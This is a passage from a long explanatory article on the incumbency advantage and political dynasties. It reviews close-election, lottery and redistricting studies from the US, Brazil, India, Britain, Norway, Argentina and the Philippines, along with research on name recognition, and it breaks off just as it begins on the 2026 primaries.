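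Narrow winners and losers should be about equally able, so a negative estimate of the incumbency advantage means something about holding the office hurts the winners or their parties.

Poor public services may be one reason office becomes a handicap. Uppal's 2009 study of India, as Descamps and colleagues summarize it, found a larger incumbency disadvantage in states with lower incomes, higher unemployment and worse public services. Voters there may blame whoever is in office, while the runner-up has no record to defend. Similarly, where corruption is widespread, voters may assume that anyone in office is corrupt. Descamps and colleagues also describe an argument that corrupt networks take time to build, so voters can limit the damage by replacing politicians often, even without proof that a particular one is corrupt.

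Klašnja and Titiunik attribute the incumbency disadvantage in Brazil to term limits combined with weak parties. Mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so voters can't reward or punish a second-term mayor at the next mayoral election. A strong party could still demand good behavior in return for help with the mayor's later career, but a weak party has little to offer, and a mayor who may soon leave the party has little reason to protect its reputation. The mayor can then govern badly and hurt the party at the next election. This explains losses by the mayor's party better than losses by individual mayors who can run again.

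*Incumbency Bias*, by the Notre Dame political scientist Luis Schiumerini, offers a more general account of Latin America by comparing governors in Argentina with mayors in Brazil and Chile. In his theory, office helps incumbents when they can deliver what citizens expect and hurts them when they can't. Political institutions influence both capacity and expectations, for example by making a mayor responsible for schools or clinics without providing enough money to run them. Voters have limited information, so they may not be able to tell a capable mayor with no budget from an incompetent one. A bias for or against incumbents can therefore arise even when voters want good government and nobody buys votes or steals.

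The book received an honorable mention for a book prize in the Latin American Studies Association's *2026 Section Awards* (2026). According to Democracy Paradox's *Luis Schiumerini on Incumbency Bias* (2025), falling government capacity and hostility between parties are making incumbency more of a handicap than an advantage.

This theory is appealing because it can explain both advantages and disadvantages, but expectations are difficult to measure, which makes it hard to test across countries. De Magalhães and Hirvonen found that the advantage tends to be larger in richer countries (a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match) and smaller in more corrupt ones (−0.45). This would fit Schiumerini's theory if governments in poorer countries fall further short of what voters expect. But income, corruption and democracy are so closely related that 38 countries aren't enough to separate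 their effects. The income pattern also has exceptions, such as South Korea, which is rich but has no advantage, and Zambia, which is poor but has a large one.

### Candidates who do not run again

Some reported disadvantages depend on how researchers count candidates who don't run again. Imagine 100 candidates who barely won and 100 who barely lost:

| Invented example | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
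|---|---|---|
| Candidates at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Run again | 80 | 30 |
| Win the next election | 40 | 18 |
| Success among those who run again | 50% | 60% |
| Success among all who started | 40% | 18% |

Winning the first election seems to lower the chance of winning the next by 10 percentage points among candidates who ran again, but raises it by 22 points among all the original candidates, including those who did not run again.

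Comparing only the winners and losers who run again is unfair, because the losers who try again are probably the strongest ones. Researchers have found this pattern among Brazilian mayors, where the comparison can make office look like a handicap when it isn't. Counting everyone who doesn't run as not winning, as Lee did, avoids this problem, but it treats a winner who retired because of illness the same as one who ran and lost.

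De Magalhães and Hirvonen correct for this by calculating a range. Some candidates would have left politics whether they won or lost, so they add nothing to the gap between the groups. If that was true of all 20 winners who left in the example, the effect among the remaining candidates would be 22 ÷ 0.8, or 27.5 points. The true effect is then between 22 and 27.5 points. This correction can make an estimate larger but can't change its sign.

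The sign can change if researchers want to know how an incumbent would do against a challenger once both are on the ballot. Many narrow losers give up but would have run again if they had won, so researchers have to guess how those losers would have done. The calculation is

advantage on the ballot = (effect on running and winning − effect on running × assumed success) ÷ share of winners who run again

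In races for Brazil's national legislature, a narrow win adds 47 percentage points to a candidate's chance of running again and 31 points to the chance of both running again and winning. Of the narrow winners, 74% run again. For the US House, a narrow win adds 33 points to the chance of running again and 41 points to the chance of both running again and winning, and 69% of narrow winners run again. The table shows the advantage in percentage points under different guesses.

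| How often the losers who gave up would have won | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +42 | +59 |
| 58% of the time in Brazil, 77% in the United States | +5 | +22 |
| Always | −22 | +12 |

The middle row uses the success rate of winners who ran again or that of losers who ran again, whichever was higher. The last row is hard to believe, because many people who give up after a narrow defeat probably expect to lose again. So Brazilian legislators probably benefit from office, but much of the benefit may be that winning keeps them in politics. In the United States, the estimate stays positive under every guess.

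Linden estimates that holding office hurt candidates' electoral chances in India in the 1990s, even after counting those who did not run again as defeated. This method usually raises the estimated advantage of office, since winners tend to run again more often than losers, so the result is harder to dismiss as a counting problem.

### Votes against governments

Voters have also been removing governing parties in national elections. In 2024, Britain's Conservatives lost power and the Democrats lost the White House. According to Foreign Policy's *How Noboa Avoided the Incumbency Trap* (2025), incumbents had lost 22 of 27 recent national elections in Latin America, although Ecuador re-elected its president in April 2025. In November 2026, the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. *Voters were sick of incumbents* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this was only the third time in 50 years that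 a party had lost both at once.

These incumbents may have lost despite still having a personal incumbency advantage. Suppose incumbency adds 4 points and a governing party's candidate would otherwise get 49% in some district. The sitting member would get 53%. If the party then loses 6 points everywhere, the member loses with 47%, but a newcomer from the same party would have got only 43%.

Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers mostly removes the effect of swings against the government. De Magalhães and Hirvonen note that the two groups have the same mix of parties on average, so such a swing should affect both about equally.

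ABC News reports that no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican in the 2026 general election, so voters were rejecting a party more than incumbents in general. The primaries are better evidence of impatience with incumbents themselves, since seven Democratic and four Republican members lost to challengers from their own party. However, National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026) attributes much of the Republican competition to Trump's influence and redrawn districts.

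Descamps and colleagues measured the national advantage separately, using presidential and parliamentary elections since 1945. Narrowly winning made a party about 10 percentage points more likely to be in power six months after its term was due to end, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak and the effect was gone within three years. The effect was negative in Latin America and in Asia and Oceania. In the least democratic countries, governments often kept power by manipulating or delaying elections, and after 17% of national elections there, the next election was late or never held.

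A ruler can be secure while legislators are not. In Africa, a narrow national win raised a party's chance of staying in power beyond its term by 42 percentage points, while the average advantage for individual legislators was only 8 points. Uganda has had the same president since 1986, but its legislators seem to gain no electoral advantage from holding their seats. De Magalhães and Hirvonen attribute this pattern partly to dominant leaders who control nominations and force legislators out before they can build their own support.

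## How holding office helps relatives win later

Some of what a politician gains from office may pass to a son, niece or widow. This inherited advantage is harder to measure than the politician's own because it can take decades to appear and few politicians have a relative who reaches the same level. Dal Bó and colleagues studied all 11,463 people who served in the US Congress from 1789 to 1996. Of those who served a single term, 6.9% had a relative who entered Congress after them, compared with 9.5% of those who served longer.

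The gap grew slightly, to 2.9 percentage points, with controls for state, year, age, occupation and education and without some members whose families might distort the comparison. But selection could produce the same gap, because the records don't cover everything that makes a family successful.

### Two explanations with the same slope

The model that Dal Bó and colleagues use shows why more controls can't fully solve this. In that model a person's power is y = α + βk + luck, where *k* is political capital. The successor starts out with capital δk + γy, where δ is what the family passes on anyway and γ is what power adds. The successor's power follows the same rule, so

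y(successor) = α + βδk + βγy + new luck

If researchers could observe *k*, they could estimate the last two effects separately. They can observe only *y*. The rule for power implies that k = (y − α − luck) ÷ β, and substituting this gives

y(successor) = α(1 − δ) + (δ + βγ)y − δ·luck + new luck

The two effects now appear only as a sum, δ + βγ.

Suppose that β is 1. In one imaginary country, δ is 0.4 and γ is zero, so talent and money run in families and office adds nothing. In another, δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.3. The sum is 0.4 in both, so parents and children will resemble each other about equally as long as luck plays only a small part in politics. But if one politician gains an extra unit of power through luck alone, the successor gains nothing in the first country and 0.3 in the second.

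### Narrow first re-elections to the US House

Dal Bó and colleagues looked for this kind of luck among House members running for re-election for the first time. All of them had already served a term, so the comparison measures the effect of staying in Congress, not of getting there. The researchers had little choice, because their family records covered only people who had served.

The analysis excludes three groups of members of Congress. The first is members born after 1910, who had less time to be followed by a relative before the data end. The second is members who died in office, because a relative sometimes takes over the seat by custom, which has little to do with how long the member served. The third is members who already had a relative in Congress, because members of one family are not independent cases.

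| Margin of the first re-election race | Narrow winners later followed by a relative | Narrow losers later followed by a relative | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5 points | 8.2% of 267 | 3.6% of 253 | 4.7 (2.1) |
| Under 5 points | 7.8% of 591 | 4.0% of 475 | 3.8 (1.5) |

Narrow winners were about twice as likely as narrow losers to have a relative enter Congress later, but this finding rests on few cases. In the closest races, the percentages correspond to about 22 winners and 9 losers with such a relative. By a rough calculation, if three fewer winners had had one, the difference would have fallen just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence from the wider group of races is more reassuring, with about 46 such winners and 19 such losers.

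Narrow winners and narrow losers were similar on 11 of the 12 characteristics that Dal Bó and colleagues checked, but 78.7% of the winners had held public office before entering Congress, compared with 87.0% of the losers. With 12 comparisons, one such difference is about as likely as not to appear by chance. The gap also shrank to 2 points in the wider group, and earlier office barely predicted whether a member would later have a relative in Congress. Controlling for all 12 characteristics raised the 4.7-point difference in later relatives in Congress to 5.1 points.

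The main estimate is an increase of 6.3 percentage points on a base of 5.8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 12 points (standard error 2.7). To account for losers who later returned to Congress, it uses the election result as an instrument in 3,035 races with margins under 25 points.

Dal Bó and colleagues' conclusion that a longer career doubles the chance of a dynasty comes from the upper end of their results. They estimated an effect of 6.2 percentage points in races with margins under 2.5 points, but only 3.6 both in races with margins under 5 points and in all races combined. An effect of 3.6 points is an increase of about 60%. In their 2007 draft, which used less complete family records, they put the increase at about 70%. These effects are all large, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "doubles".

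They also estimated that going from one term to two raised the chance that a relative would later serve in Congress by about 3 percentage points, while going from five to six raised it by about 1 point. If most of the benefit comes early, comparisons between politicians who have all served for some time will show less of it.

The estimated effect of a long career was 14.9 points in the South and 4.0 points elsewhere. This 11-point gap could easily be chance, because the Southern estimate comes from 576 members and has a standard error of 7.1 points. A larger effect in the South would fit the region's history of one-party politics and powerful families.

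### Good and bad years for the party

Dal Bó and colleagues used the re-election rate of a member's party colleagues as their second instrument. For a Democrat first seeking re-election in California in 1892, for example, this would be the share of other California Democrats who won re-election that year.

With this instrument, a long career raised the chance of a later relative in Congress by 5.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3. A father and son may both benefit from the same popular party, so Dal Bó and colleagues ignored relatives who entered Congress less than ten years after the member's re-election race. The estimate rose to 6.4 points. In a state with only two or three members from a party, one member's popularity may also help the others win. Using only larger groups of colleagues raised the estimate to 8.3 points, the only one of the three that is statistically significant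 at the 5% level.

None of these results would be convincing alone, and ten years may be too short a gap in a state where one party stays strong for generations. But the results are close to the estimates from narrow elections, a method with different weaknesses.

### Legislators and doctors

Children often follow their parents into a profession, so Dal Bó and colleagues asked whether politics is unusual. They divided the share of people in an occupation whose father had the same occupation by the share of all fathers who had it. A result of 1 would mean that a father's job made no difference.

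| Occupation | Father in the same occupation | Share of all fathers in it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 14.39% | 2.72% | 5 |
| Lawyer | 10.16% | 0.57% | 18 |
| Doctor | 13.91% | 0.59% | 24 |
| Economist | 1.54% | 0.04% | 37 |
| Member of Congress | 3.55% | 0.01% | 354 |

The ratio for Congress is deliberately cautious because it is calculated with far more legislators among the fathers than there really were. Even if legislators had been as common as economists, their ratio would still be more than twice the ratio for economists.

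The ratio exaggerates the contrast with common occupations. If every doctor's father were a doctor, the ratio for medicine would be 100 ÷ 0.59, or about 170, so it could never reach 354. In plain percentages, doctors are about four times as likely as members of Congress to have a father in the same job. The comparison shows that a legislator's child is far more likely than a random citizen to become a legislator, but not how much of that advantage comes from the parent's time in office, because lawyers and doctors also pass on talent, money and contacts.

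Dal Bó and colleagues also found fewer dynastic members where the parties competed more evenly. They measured competition by how equally the two main parties divided the seats in each state legislature from 1880 onward. They estimate that if every state had been perfectly balanced, 4.7% of new members, instead of 7.7%, would have had a relative in Congress before them. They reason that leaders of a dominant party can nominate people they know socially and still expect to win, while a party that might lose needs its best candidate.

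It is plausible that political competition makes politics less dynastic, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from narrow elections. The relationship shrinks by more than half, and is no longer statistically significant, when states with more new members are given more weight. It is clear for senators but weak for House members, perhaps because statewide competition matters more to senators. The South also became more competitive and less dynastic over the twentieth century, and something else about the region's development could have caused both changes.

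### A lottery in Argentina

Argentina is a rare case in which a lottery gave some politicians more time in office than others. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected the whole Congress at once, but the constitution required half of the deputies to face election every two years and a third of the senators every three. Some members therefore had to serve shorter first terms. In January 1984, Congress drew lots to give deputies two or four years and senators three, six or nine.

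In *The Causes of Political Dynasties in Democratic Countries*, Rossi (2009) found that about 10% of the 254 deputies and 46 senators had a relative who later entered Congress. Deputies who drew four-year terms served about 1.4 years longer in total than those who drew two-year terms. Using the assigned terms as instruments, Rossi estimated that each extra year in Congress raised the chance that a relative would later serve there by 1.6 percentage points.

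The lottery removes the concern that winners had better campaigns. However, Rossi's main calculation also uses the difference between deputies and senators as an instrument, and the lottery didn't determine who served in which chamber. Senators served longer, but they may also have come from better-connected families. Rossi reports that controlling for the chamber doesn't change his conclusions, so this is less worrying. The small sample is a larger problem. Only about 31 of the 300 legislators had a later relative in Congress, and the standard error is 1.0 point per year, so the interval for the effect of five extra years runs from about −2 to +18 points.

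A longer term might also have helped relatives by letting the legislator do a better job. Rossi controlled for attendance, speeches and bills, but the estimate hardly changed. He thinks relatives benefit mainly from a better-known family name.

### Winning a first election in the Philippines

*Family and Politics* (Querubin, 2016) compares Philippine candidates who barely won or barely lost their first election. The winners were about five times as likely as losers who never served to have a relative in office later. Fiva and Smith give Querubin's estimate as 12 percentage points. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 15% of the winners and 3% of these losers later had a relative in office.

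The Philippine effect may be larger than the American one partly because the losers in Querubin's study never held office. The losers in the US House had already served a term, so their relatives may already have gained much of the benefit. Public money and jobs also matter more in Philippine elections. Querubin argues that relatives gain most if they first run while the incumbent is still in office and can use those resources to help them.

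The fivefold difference may also be somewhat exaggerated, because candidates who narrowly lose a first election but win a later one are probably stronger than the other narrow losers. Comparing all the winners with only the losers who never served would leave out these stronger candidates. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true ratio could well be lower.

### No clear effect in Britain

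In *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons*, Van Coppenolle (2017) repeated the American test on members of parliament seeking their first re-election between 1837 and 1910. Many constituencies at the time elected more than one member, so a candidate who came second could still win a seat. She therefore compared only the candidates who narrowly won or lost the last seat.

Among all MPs seeking re-election for the first time, those who won and served at least two terms were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have a relative follow them into the Commons. In the 563 races decided by less than 5 points, winners were 0.1 percentage points less likely than losers to have a relative follow them. The advantage disappears when similar candidates are compared, as it would if selection explained it.

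The estimate is imprecise, however. Its interval extends about 6 points in either direction, which includes the 3.8 points found in comparable American races. Van Coppenolle's estimate of the effect of a long career, which allows for losers who came back, is even less precise, with an interval of about 10 points each way. Her study is good evidence against a very large effect in Britain, but the effect may be the same size there as in the United States.

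If they do differ, term length could be one reason. Before 1918 a British parliament lasted 4.4 years on average, more than twice as long as a term in the US House. A British MP who lost the first re-election race had already had longer to become known and meet useful people, so another term may have added less. Van Coppenolle doubts this explanation because the average American term was three years. But that average includes senators, and the American test used only House members.

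She instead prefers the explanation that a few established families already had so much influence that staying another term did little to help a newcomer's relatives. Almost half of MPs in the 1830s were later followed into the Commons by a relative. Among MPs in close first re-election races before 1910, those who already had a relative in the Commons were about 36 percentage points more likely than the others to be followed by another, and winning the race made little difference.

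If established families were holding newcomers back, the effect of a longer career should have grown as those families lost power. All twelve of Van Coppenolle's estimates for 1918 to 2001 are positive, as this would predict, but only one is statistically significant. Her data also leave out links to the House of Lords, where many heirs of powerful families sat, so they miss some relatives who succeeded in politics.

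### Norway and the other results together

Norwegian voters choose a party, and local party meetings rank its candidates. Even so, Fiva and Smith found that narrowly winning a seat made a candidate about 24 percentage points more likely to win one at the next election. But it had no detectable effect on whether the candidate's relatives later entered parliament or the cabinet. About 4% of both narrow winners and narrow losers had a relative who did.

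Fiva and Smith's data had an advantage over the American researchers' data because it included candidates who never won. Fiva and Smith had to search for many of those candidates' family ties themselves and may have missed some. But missing ties among losers would make winning look more useful to relatives than it is, so the missing ties can't explain why the study found no effect.

The table compares the results. The American and British figures come from races with margins under 5 points and are not corrected for losers who returned to office.

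| Country | What is compared | Change in the chance of a later relative in office | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Winning or losing a first re-election | +3.8 points | +1 to +7 |
| Britain, 1837–1910 | Winning or losing a first re-election | −0.1 points | −6 to +6 |
| Norway | Winning or losing a seat | −1.9 points | −6 to +2 |
| Argentina | Five more years in Congress | +8 points | −2 to +18 |

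Norway's result is the hardest to reconcile with the American one, but the two intervals overlap between 1 and 2 points, so both countries could have a small positive effect. Many of the Norwegian "losers" also won seats at other elections. They served 1.1 terms on average, compared with 2.8 for the winners, so the Norwegian comparison, too, is mostly between shorter and longer careers.

Evidence from four countries, with different periods, term lengths and definitions of a relative, is not enough to establish that relatives inherit an advantage where voters choose between individuals but not where they choose between parties. Fiva and Smith interpret their result in roughly this way, and in the version published in 2018 they call for more research on networks inside parties. Rossi found a positive effect in Argentina, where deputies also run on closed lists, but his estimate is too imprecise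 to refute the idea.

### Party leaders and ministers

Norway has about as many dynasties as the United States, so something else must explain them if narrow wins don't. Fiva and Smith looked at the 519 people who won seats between 1953 and 1981. About 8% of those who had ever been first on their party's list later had a relative in parliament or the cabinet, compared with 2% of those who had never been first. The figure was 12% for members who had served in the cabinet and 4% for the rest. The number of terms served made no difference.

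Being first on the list was still associated with a gain of about 7 points after Fiva and Smith controlled for terms served, cabinet experience, party, district and occupation. The result for ministers is less certain. Only 76 members had cabinet experience, so 12% is about nine people, and the difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual level after controls.

These figures could mean that a high position gives a politician more to pass on than an ordinary seat. A party leader, for example, can introduce a daughter to the local party's influential members. The figures could equally mean that parties promote people from capable or well-connected families, whose children would have done well anyway. In the model's terms, leaders may have more *k*, more *y* or both. Close elections can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because candidates at the top of the list rarely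 come close to losing.

Britain shows a similar pattern. Van Coppenolle found that between 1837 and 1910, MPs related to a former cabinet minister were about 8 percentage points more likely to enter the cabinet than other members of political families, when only about 6% of all MPs ever entered it. Having a relative who had been an ordinary MP made almost no difference. She does not call this an effect of the relative's office, because prime ministers did not choose their colleagues at random.

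### Were the narrow winners already from political families?

All the close-election studies assume that narrow winners and narrow losers come from similar families. Sonnet (2020), in *Essays on Dynastic Politics and Political Participation*, tested this with data from Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines and the United States. He found that, on average, winners of close races were about 6 percentage points more likely than losers to come from a family that had already held office. The difference was clearest in Pakistan, where 22.7% of candidates who won by less than 10 points had an earlier relative in office, compared with 12.7% of those who lost by less than that. In the Philippines, the estimates ranged from +9 to −17 points depending on which races he included, and he found no clear difference using his main method.

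He considers fraud an unlikely cause. He thinks it more likely that extremely close races are too rare, so researchers have to include races with wider margins, which the better-connected candidate tends to win. If so, the imbalance should shrink as the margin narrows. But across the four countries, it grew from about 4 points in all races to about 13 in races with margins under 5 points. The estimates from closer races are less precise, so the increase may be noise, but it gives some reason to doubt his explanation.

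The main results of Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the same American records as Sonnet, are mostly safe from the imbalance Sonnet found because they left out everyone with an earlier relative in Congress. When they put these members back and controlled for their family ties, the estimated effect of a long career fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7 points. The imbalance is also largest in races from 1946 to 1988, and Sonnet found none before 1882. The average close race in the study by Dal Bó and colleagues took place in the 1880s.

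Even without these precautions, the bias would have been small. Members of Congress who had an earlier relative in Congress were 7.6 percentage points more likely than other members to have a later one. If narrow winners were 6 points more likely than narrow losers to have an earlier relative in Congress, this would add 0.06 × 7.6, or about half a point, to the difference between the two groups' chances of having a later one. An imbalance of 18 points, the largest that Sonnet found in the American data, would add 1.4 points. Both figures are well below the 4.7-point difference that Dal Bó and colleagues found in the closest races.

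The exclusion leaves a less direct problem because it covers relatives in Congress but not governors, mayors or state legislators, who may also help a candidate win a close race and help the next generation. But if narrow winners were, for example, 20 points more likely than narrow losers to have such relatives, having them would need to raise the chance of a later relative in Congress by more than 23 points to explain the whole 4.7 points. Both numbers seem far too high.

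The imbalance can't easily explain the British and Norwegian results either. It would exaggerate how much winning helps relatives, so correcting for it would lower estimates that are already around zero. Van Coppenolle's main comparison also leaves out MPs with earlier relatives in the Commons. Rossi's study avoids the problem because it uses a lottery, which can't favor the candidate with the stronger campaign.

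Querubin's estimate is the most vulnerable if it includes candidates from established families. In Sonnet's Philippine data, 29% of candidates already had a relative who had held office, compared with 8% in the American data. But an imbalance of 9 percentage points between winners and losers, the highest of his main estimates for the Philippines, could explain at most 9 points of a 12-point effect, even if every dynastic candidate had a relative who later held office and no other candidate did. If dynastic candidates were instead 30 points more likely than others to have such a relative, the imbalance would explain just under 3 points, and the effect of winning would still be about 9.

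## Name recognition and familiarity with voters

Relatives of politicians often share their surname, so voters may know a newcomer's name before the campaign begins. Sitting members have had their own names in the news for years. Name recognition is therefore an obvious explanation for both the personal incumbency advantage and the inherited one. For a known name to win votes, several things have to happen:

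1. Holding office puts the name in front of voters, for instance through news coverage and mailings.
2. Voters remember it, at least well enough to recognize it on a ballot.
3. They infer something from it, such as that the candidate is competent or likely to win.
4. That inference changes how some of them vote.

The first two steps are easy to document. *The Incumbent in the Living Room* (Prior 2006) uses surveys from 1958 to 1968 in which 44% of Americans could recall their House incumbent's name and 27% could recall the challenger's. When interviewers gave people both names, 64% could pick out the incumbent, though some were probably guessing.

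The third step can happen through bare familiarity, where voters know only the name, or through reputation, where they also know something about the person. Hayes and McKee (2007) take the second view, that incumbents' names win votes because voters associate them with good things the incumbents have done. The difference matters because bare familiarity could help an incompetent incumbent as much as a good one, while a reputation for helping constituents has to be earned, at least by someone in the family.

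### Experiments with invented names

A 1989 experiment showed that familiarity alone can lead people to think a name is famous. Psychologists gave students a list of invented names, including Sebastian Weisdorf, then asked which names on a longer list belonged to famous people. According to Simons and Chabris in *All Publicity is Good Publicity*, students asked right away knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous. Students asked a day later were a bit more likely to think he was, because the name felt familiar and they no longer knew why.

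Kam and Zechmeister (2013), in *Name Recognition and Candidate Support*, tested whether this kind of familiarity wins votes. In one of their three laboratory experiments, participants chose between two invented candidates, Mike Williams and Ben Griffin. With no other information, about two thirds chose Williams, who had the more common surname and was listed first. When the researchers repeatedly flashed Griffin's name on a screen, too briefly for participants to be sure they had seen it, support for Williams fell by about 13 percentage points, leaving him narrowly ahead.

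*Guest Post by Cindy Kam and Liz Zechmeister* explains the effect of name recognition by arguing that people think a familiar candidate has a better chance of winning and prefer to back a likely winner. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because people also tend to expect a candidate they already like to win.

The effect faded once participants learned which candidate was the incumbent. This suggests that familiarity alone does little for incumbents among voters who know who holds the seat. It could still help incumbents among the many voters who don't know, and relatives running for an open seat.

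A shift of 13 points is much larger than we should expect in a real election, where advertising and news would outweigh a name flashed on a screen. Kam and Zechmeister therefore also put up yard signs showing only an invented name during a local election. In a later survey, people who had been near the signs supported the invented candidate more than a comparison group did. But the candidate wasn't on the ballot, so the signs could affect only what people told interviewers.

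In *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*, Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015) studied real candidates and official results. They worked with four campaigns, randomly choosing 88 voting precincts to receive signs and comparing them with 78 that neither received signs nor bordered a precinct that did. Simons and Chabris put the average gain in such experiments at about 1.7 points. The effect of a name alone may be even smaller, because three of the four signs also indicated the candidate's party or ideology, and one of those three attacked the opponent in a race for governor.

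### An incumbent's old and new voters

Redistricting works somewhat like randomly assigning voters to incumbents, which researchers can't do. Every ten years, it gives most House members a district that combines territory they already represented with new territory. *Old voters, new voters, and the personal vote* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2000) compared members' results in the two parts, using elections from 1872 to 1990.

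The incumbent's vote share in each part is roughly

V(old) = L(old) + P + C

V(new) = L(new) + C

L is the usual support for the incumbent's party in that part of the district. P is the personal vote, which the incumbent receives for having represented those voters before. C is anything that affects both parts equally, above all the quality of the challenger, who is the same person in both. Subtracting the second line from the first removes C:

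P = [V(old) − V(new)] − [L(old) − L(new)]

Suppose an incumbent gets 62% of the vote in the old part of a redrawn district and 55% in the new part, where the party's usual support is 54% and 52%, respectively. Party support explains 2 points of the 7-point gap, so the personal vote is 5 points. If the total incumbency advantage were also 7 points, the remaining 2 would come from other sources, such as weak challengers.

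This comparison separates the direct benefit of being the incumbent from the benefit of deterring strong opponents. Erikson and Titiunik could measure only the sum of the two. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart found that a large fraction of the incumbency advantage comes from the personal vote rather than the quality of challengers.

Born (2025) defines the personal vote as goodwill from helping individual constituents, bringing money to the district and being well known, so it is broader than name recognition. The gap between old and new voters is therefore a rough upper limit on what name recognition contributes. The limit is rough because some new voters already know the incumbent from regional news or learn the name during the campaign, which makes the gap smaller.

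Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart found that incumbents built larger personal votes in the areas where they were most vulnerable. This could mean that incumbents work harder there, which would favor reputation over mere familiarity as the explanation. But it could also happen if incumbents were equally well known everywhere, because most people in friendly areas would vote for them anyway, leaving fewer votes to gain.

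### Did television enlarge the advantage?

If familiarity wins votes, a new way of reaching voters should increase the incumbency advantage. Television spread across the United States shortly before the advantage of House members rose from 2 or 3 points in the early 1950s to about 8 in the late 1960s. The share of congressional districts with a television station grew from 37% in 1952 to 80% in 1970.

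Prior argues that local television favored incumbents from the start. Stations needed cheap public affairs programs to satisfy their regulator, and Congress had its own studios, where members could record a five-minute film for about $12 that might have cost several hundred dollars elsewhere. More than three quarters of House members, by one estimate, had regular programs on stations back home in 1965, and challengers had nothing comparable.

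He expected television to have the largest effect on people with little education, because they often found newspapers hard to read. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, the estimated chance of voting for the incumbent was 56% in districts with no television station and 64% in districts with three. These voters also knew more about the incumbent where there were more stations, but no more about the challenger. Among people with an average level of education, television made almost no difference to the vote. The effect was also concentrated among people who watched a lot of campaign coverage, which is what we would expect if television caused it.

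In the official results, television added up to 2.8 points to incumbents' vote share in 1968. Prior concludes that television accounts for about a third of the incumbency advantage in the late 1960s, or about a quarter by Gelman and King's measure. However, districts with many stations differed from other districts in ways that his controls may have missed. Comparing the same districts before and after they got their first station would have been more convincing, but redistricting and uncontested races left too few usable cases.

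Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, used a different comparison and found little evidence that television helps incumbents. Some counties receive their television from a neighboring state, so residents see little news about their own governor and senators. If television helps incumbents, incumbent governors and senators should do worse in these counties. In races from the 1950s to the 1990s, the estimated effect was small, statistically insignificant and not consistently positive.

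Prior objects that nobody can check how much coverage out-of-state stations gave these incumbents in the early years. He adds that advertising across a state border is expensive, so incumbents may dominate television advertising there even more than at home. The first objection is weaker for later years. A researcher quoted in Niskanen Center's *Can TV news keep politics local* found that voters who receive in-state television know more about their senators and governor. Coverage seems able to inform voters without making them view the incumbent more favorably.

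Both results could be correct. Candidates for senator or governor are usually fairly well known, so local television may not add much to the incumbent's lead, while many House challengers were almost unknown. But television can't easily explain the growth in the incumbency advantage that Ansolabehere and Snyder found for officials such as state auditors, who presumably rarely appeared on the evening news.

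### Hometown candidates in Norway

Under Norway's closed lists, a well-known candidate can attract votes only for the whole party. In *Local Candidates and Distributive Politics under Closed-list Proportional Representation*, Fiva, Halse and Smith (2018) tested whether candidates do this in their hometowns. They compared the hometowns of candidates who narrowly won a seat with those of candidates who narrowly lost, using elections from 1953 to 2013.

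They measured how each party's vote share in the town, relative to the rest of the district, changed by the next election. A narrow win raised this relative share by 1.1 percentage points (standard error 0.2). Turnout didn't clearly change, so the extra votes probably came from supporters of other parties and not from people who would otherwise have stayed home.

One possible reason is that members of parliament direct public money to their hometowns. Fiva and colleagues looked at new bridges on national roads, central government jobs and investment grants, and found no sign that the winners' hometowns received more. The evidence against a benefit is strongest for bridges, where they could rule out all but a tiny one. For grants, the confidence interval includes a gain of about half a standard deviation.

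The candidate's place on the next list is a better explanation. When the comparison began, the party's top candidate was a local in about half of the towns. By the next election, this share had fallen slightly after a narrow win and much more after a narrow loss. Winning did not affect whether the second candidate on the list was a local. Voters therefore seem to respond to having a local candidate at the top of the list, and the party chooses that candidate.

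This is weaker evidence for name recognition than it may appear. Norwegian ballots usually list the candidates' home municipalities, so a voter could favor the local candidate without having heard the name. A district also has about 25 municipalities, so a gain of 1.1 points in an average-sized municipality adds less than 0.05 points to the party's district result. That is too small to explain why narrow winners in Norway were 24 points more likely to win a seat next time. Their advantage must come mostly from the party members who rank the candidates, which may also be why Fiva and Smith found no benefit for relatives.

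### The surname as a brand

A surname could help a candidate more where voters choose between individuals. Brian Feinstein studied candidates for Congress in a 2010 paper. According to Time's *Political Dynasties Return*, he found that the children of earlier candidates had an advantage of 0.72 to 7.90 percentage points in open-seat races, and that voters rated them as more likable. The range looks like a confidence interval, so the estimate is probably about 4.3 points.

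Studying open seats makes this a fairer test, but politicians' children may also have more money or better contacts, and they can wait for a seat they are likely to win. The likability ratings suggest that voters react to something about the candidates themselves, but that could just as easily be charm or campaign experience as the name. A more direct test would compare relatives who share the politician's surname with equally close relatives who don't.

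People who study campaigns often call a political surname a brand. Jeanne Zaino, a professor of campaign management quoted in PBS's *Will political kin mean ballot box win*, says that voters learn from the name what to expect and where a candidate may stand on the issues. The name is therefore a kind of inherited reputation. Participants in the laboratory could learn nothing about Griffin from his name, whereas voters can associate a name like Kennedy with a party and a set of views.

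A family's political brand can also put voters off. Jonathan Bush, a cousin of George W. Bush, ran for the Republican nomination for governor of Maine in 2026 and lost. *Can a Bush Republican still win in Maine?* (Roth, 2026) described his campaign as a test of whether establishment-style Republicans could still compete in Trump's party. Republican voters knew the Bush name, but many of them probably associated it with a wing of the party they disliked.

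Candidates seem aware of the problem. In 2026, Jim Kingston ran for the Georgia congressional seat his father, Jack, had once held. A political scientist told ABC News (2026) that Kingston was trying both to use his father's political history and to distance himself from it.

### Famous names on the ballot in 2026

Voters in a general election can rely on party labels, so a familiar name matters less. Prior notes that Americans have become worse at recalling House candidates' names since the late 1960s, and that recall of challengers has fallen more than recall of incumbents. Incumbents therefore remained better known, but their advantage in votes shrank as party loyalty recovered. Being better known apparently wins few votes from people who have already decided on a party.

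In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so names should matter more. The results in 2026 were mixed:

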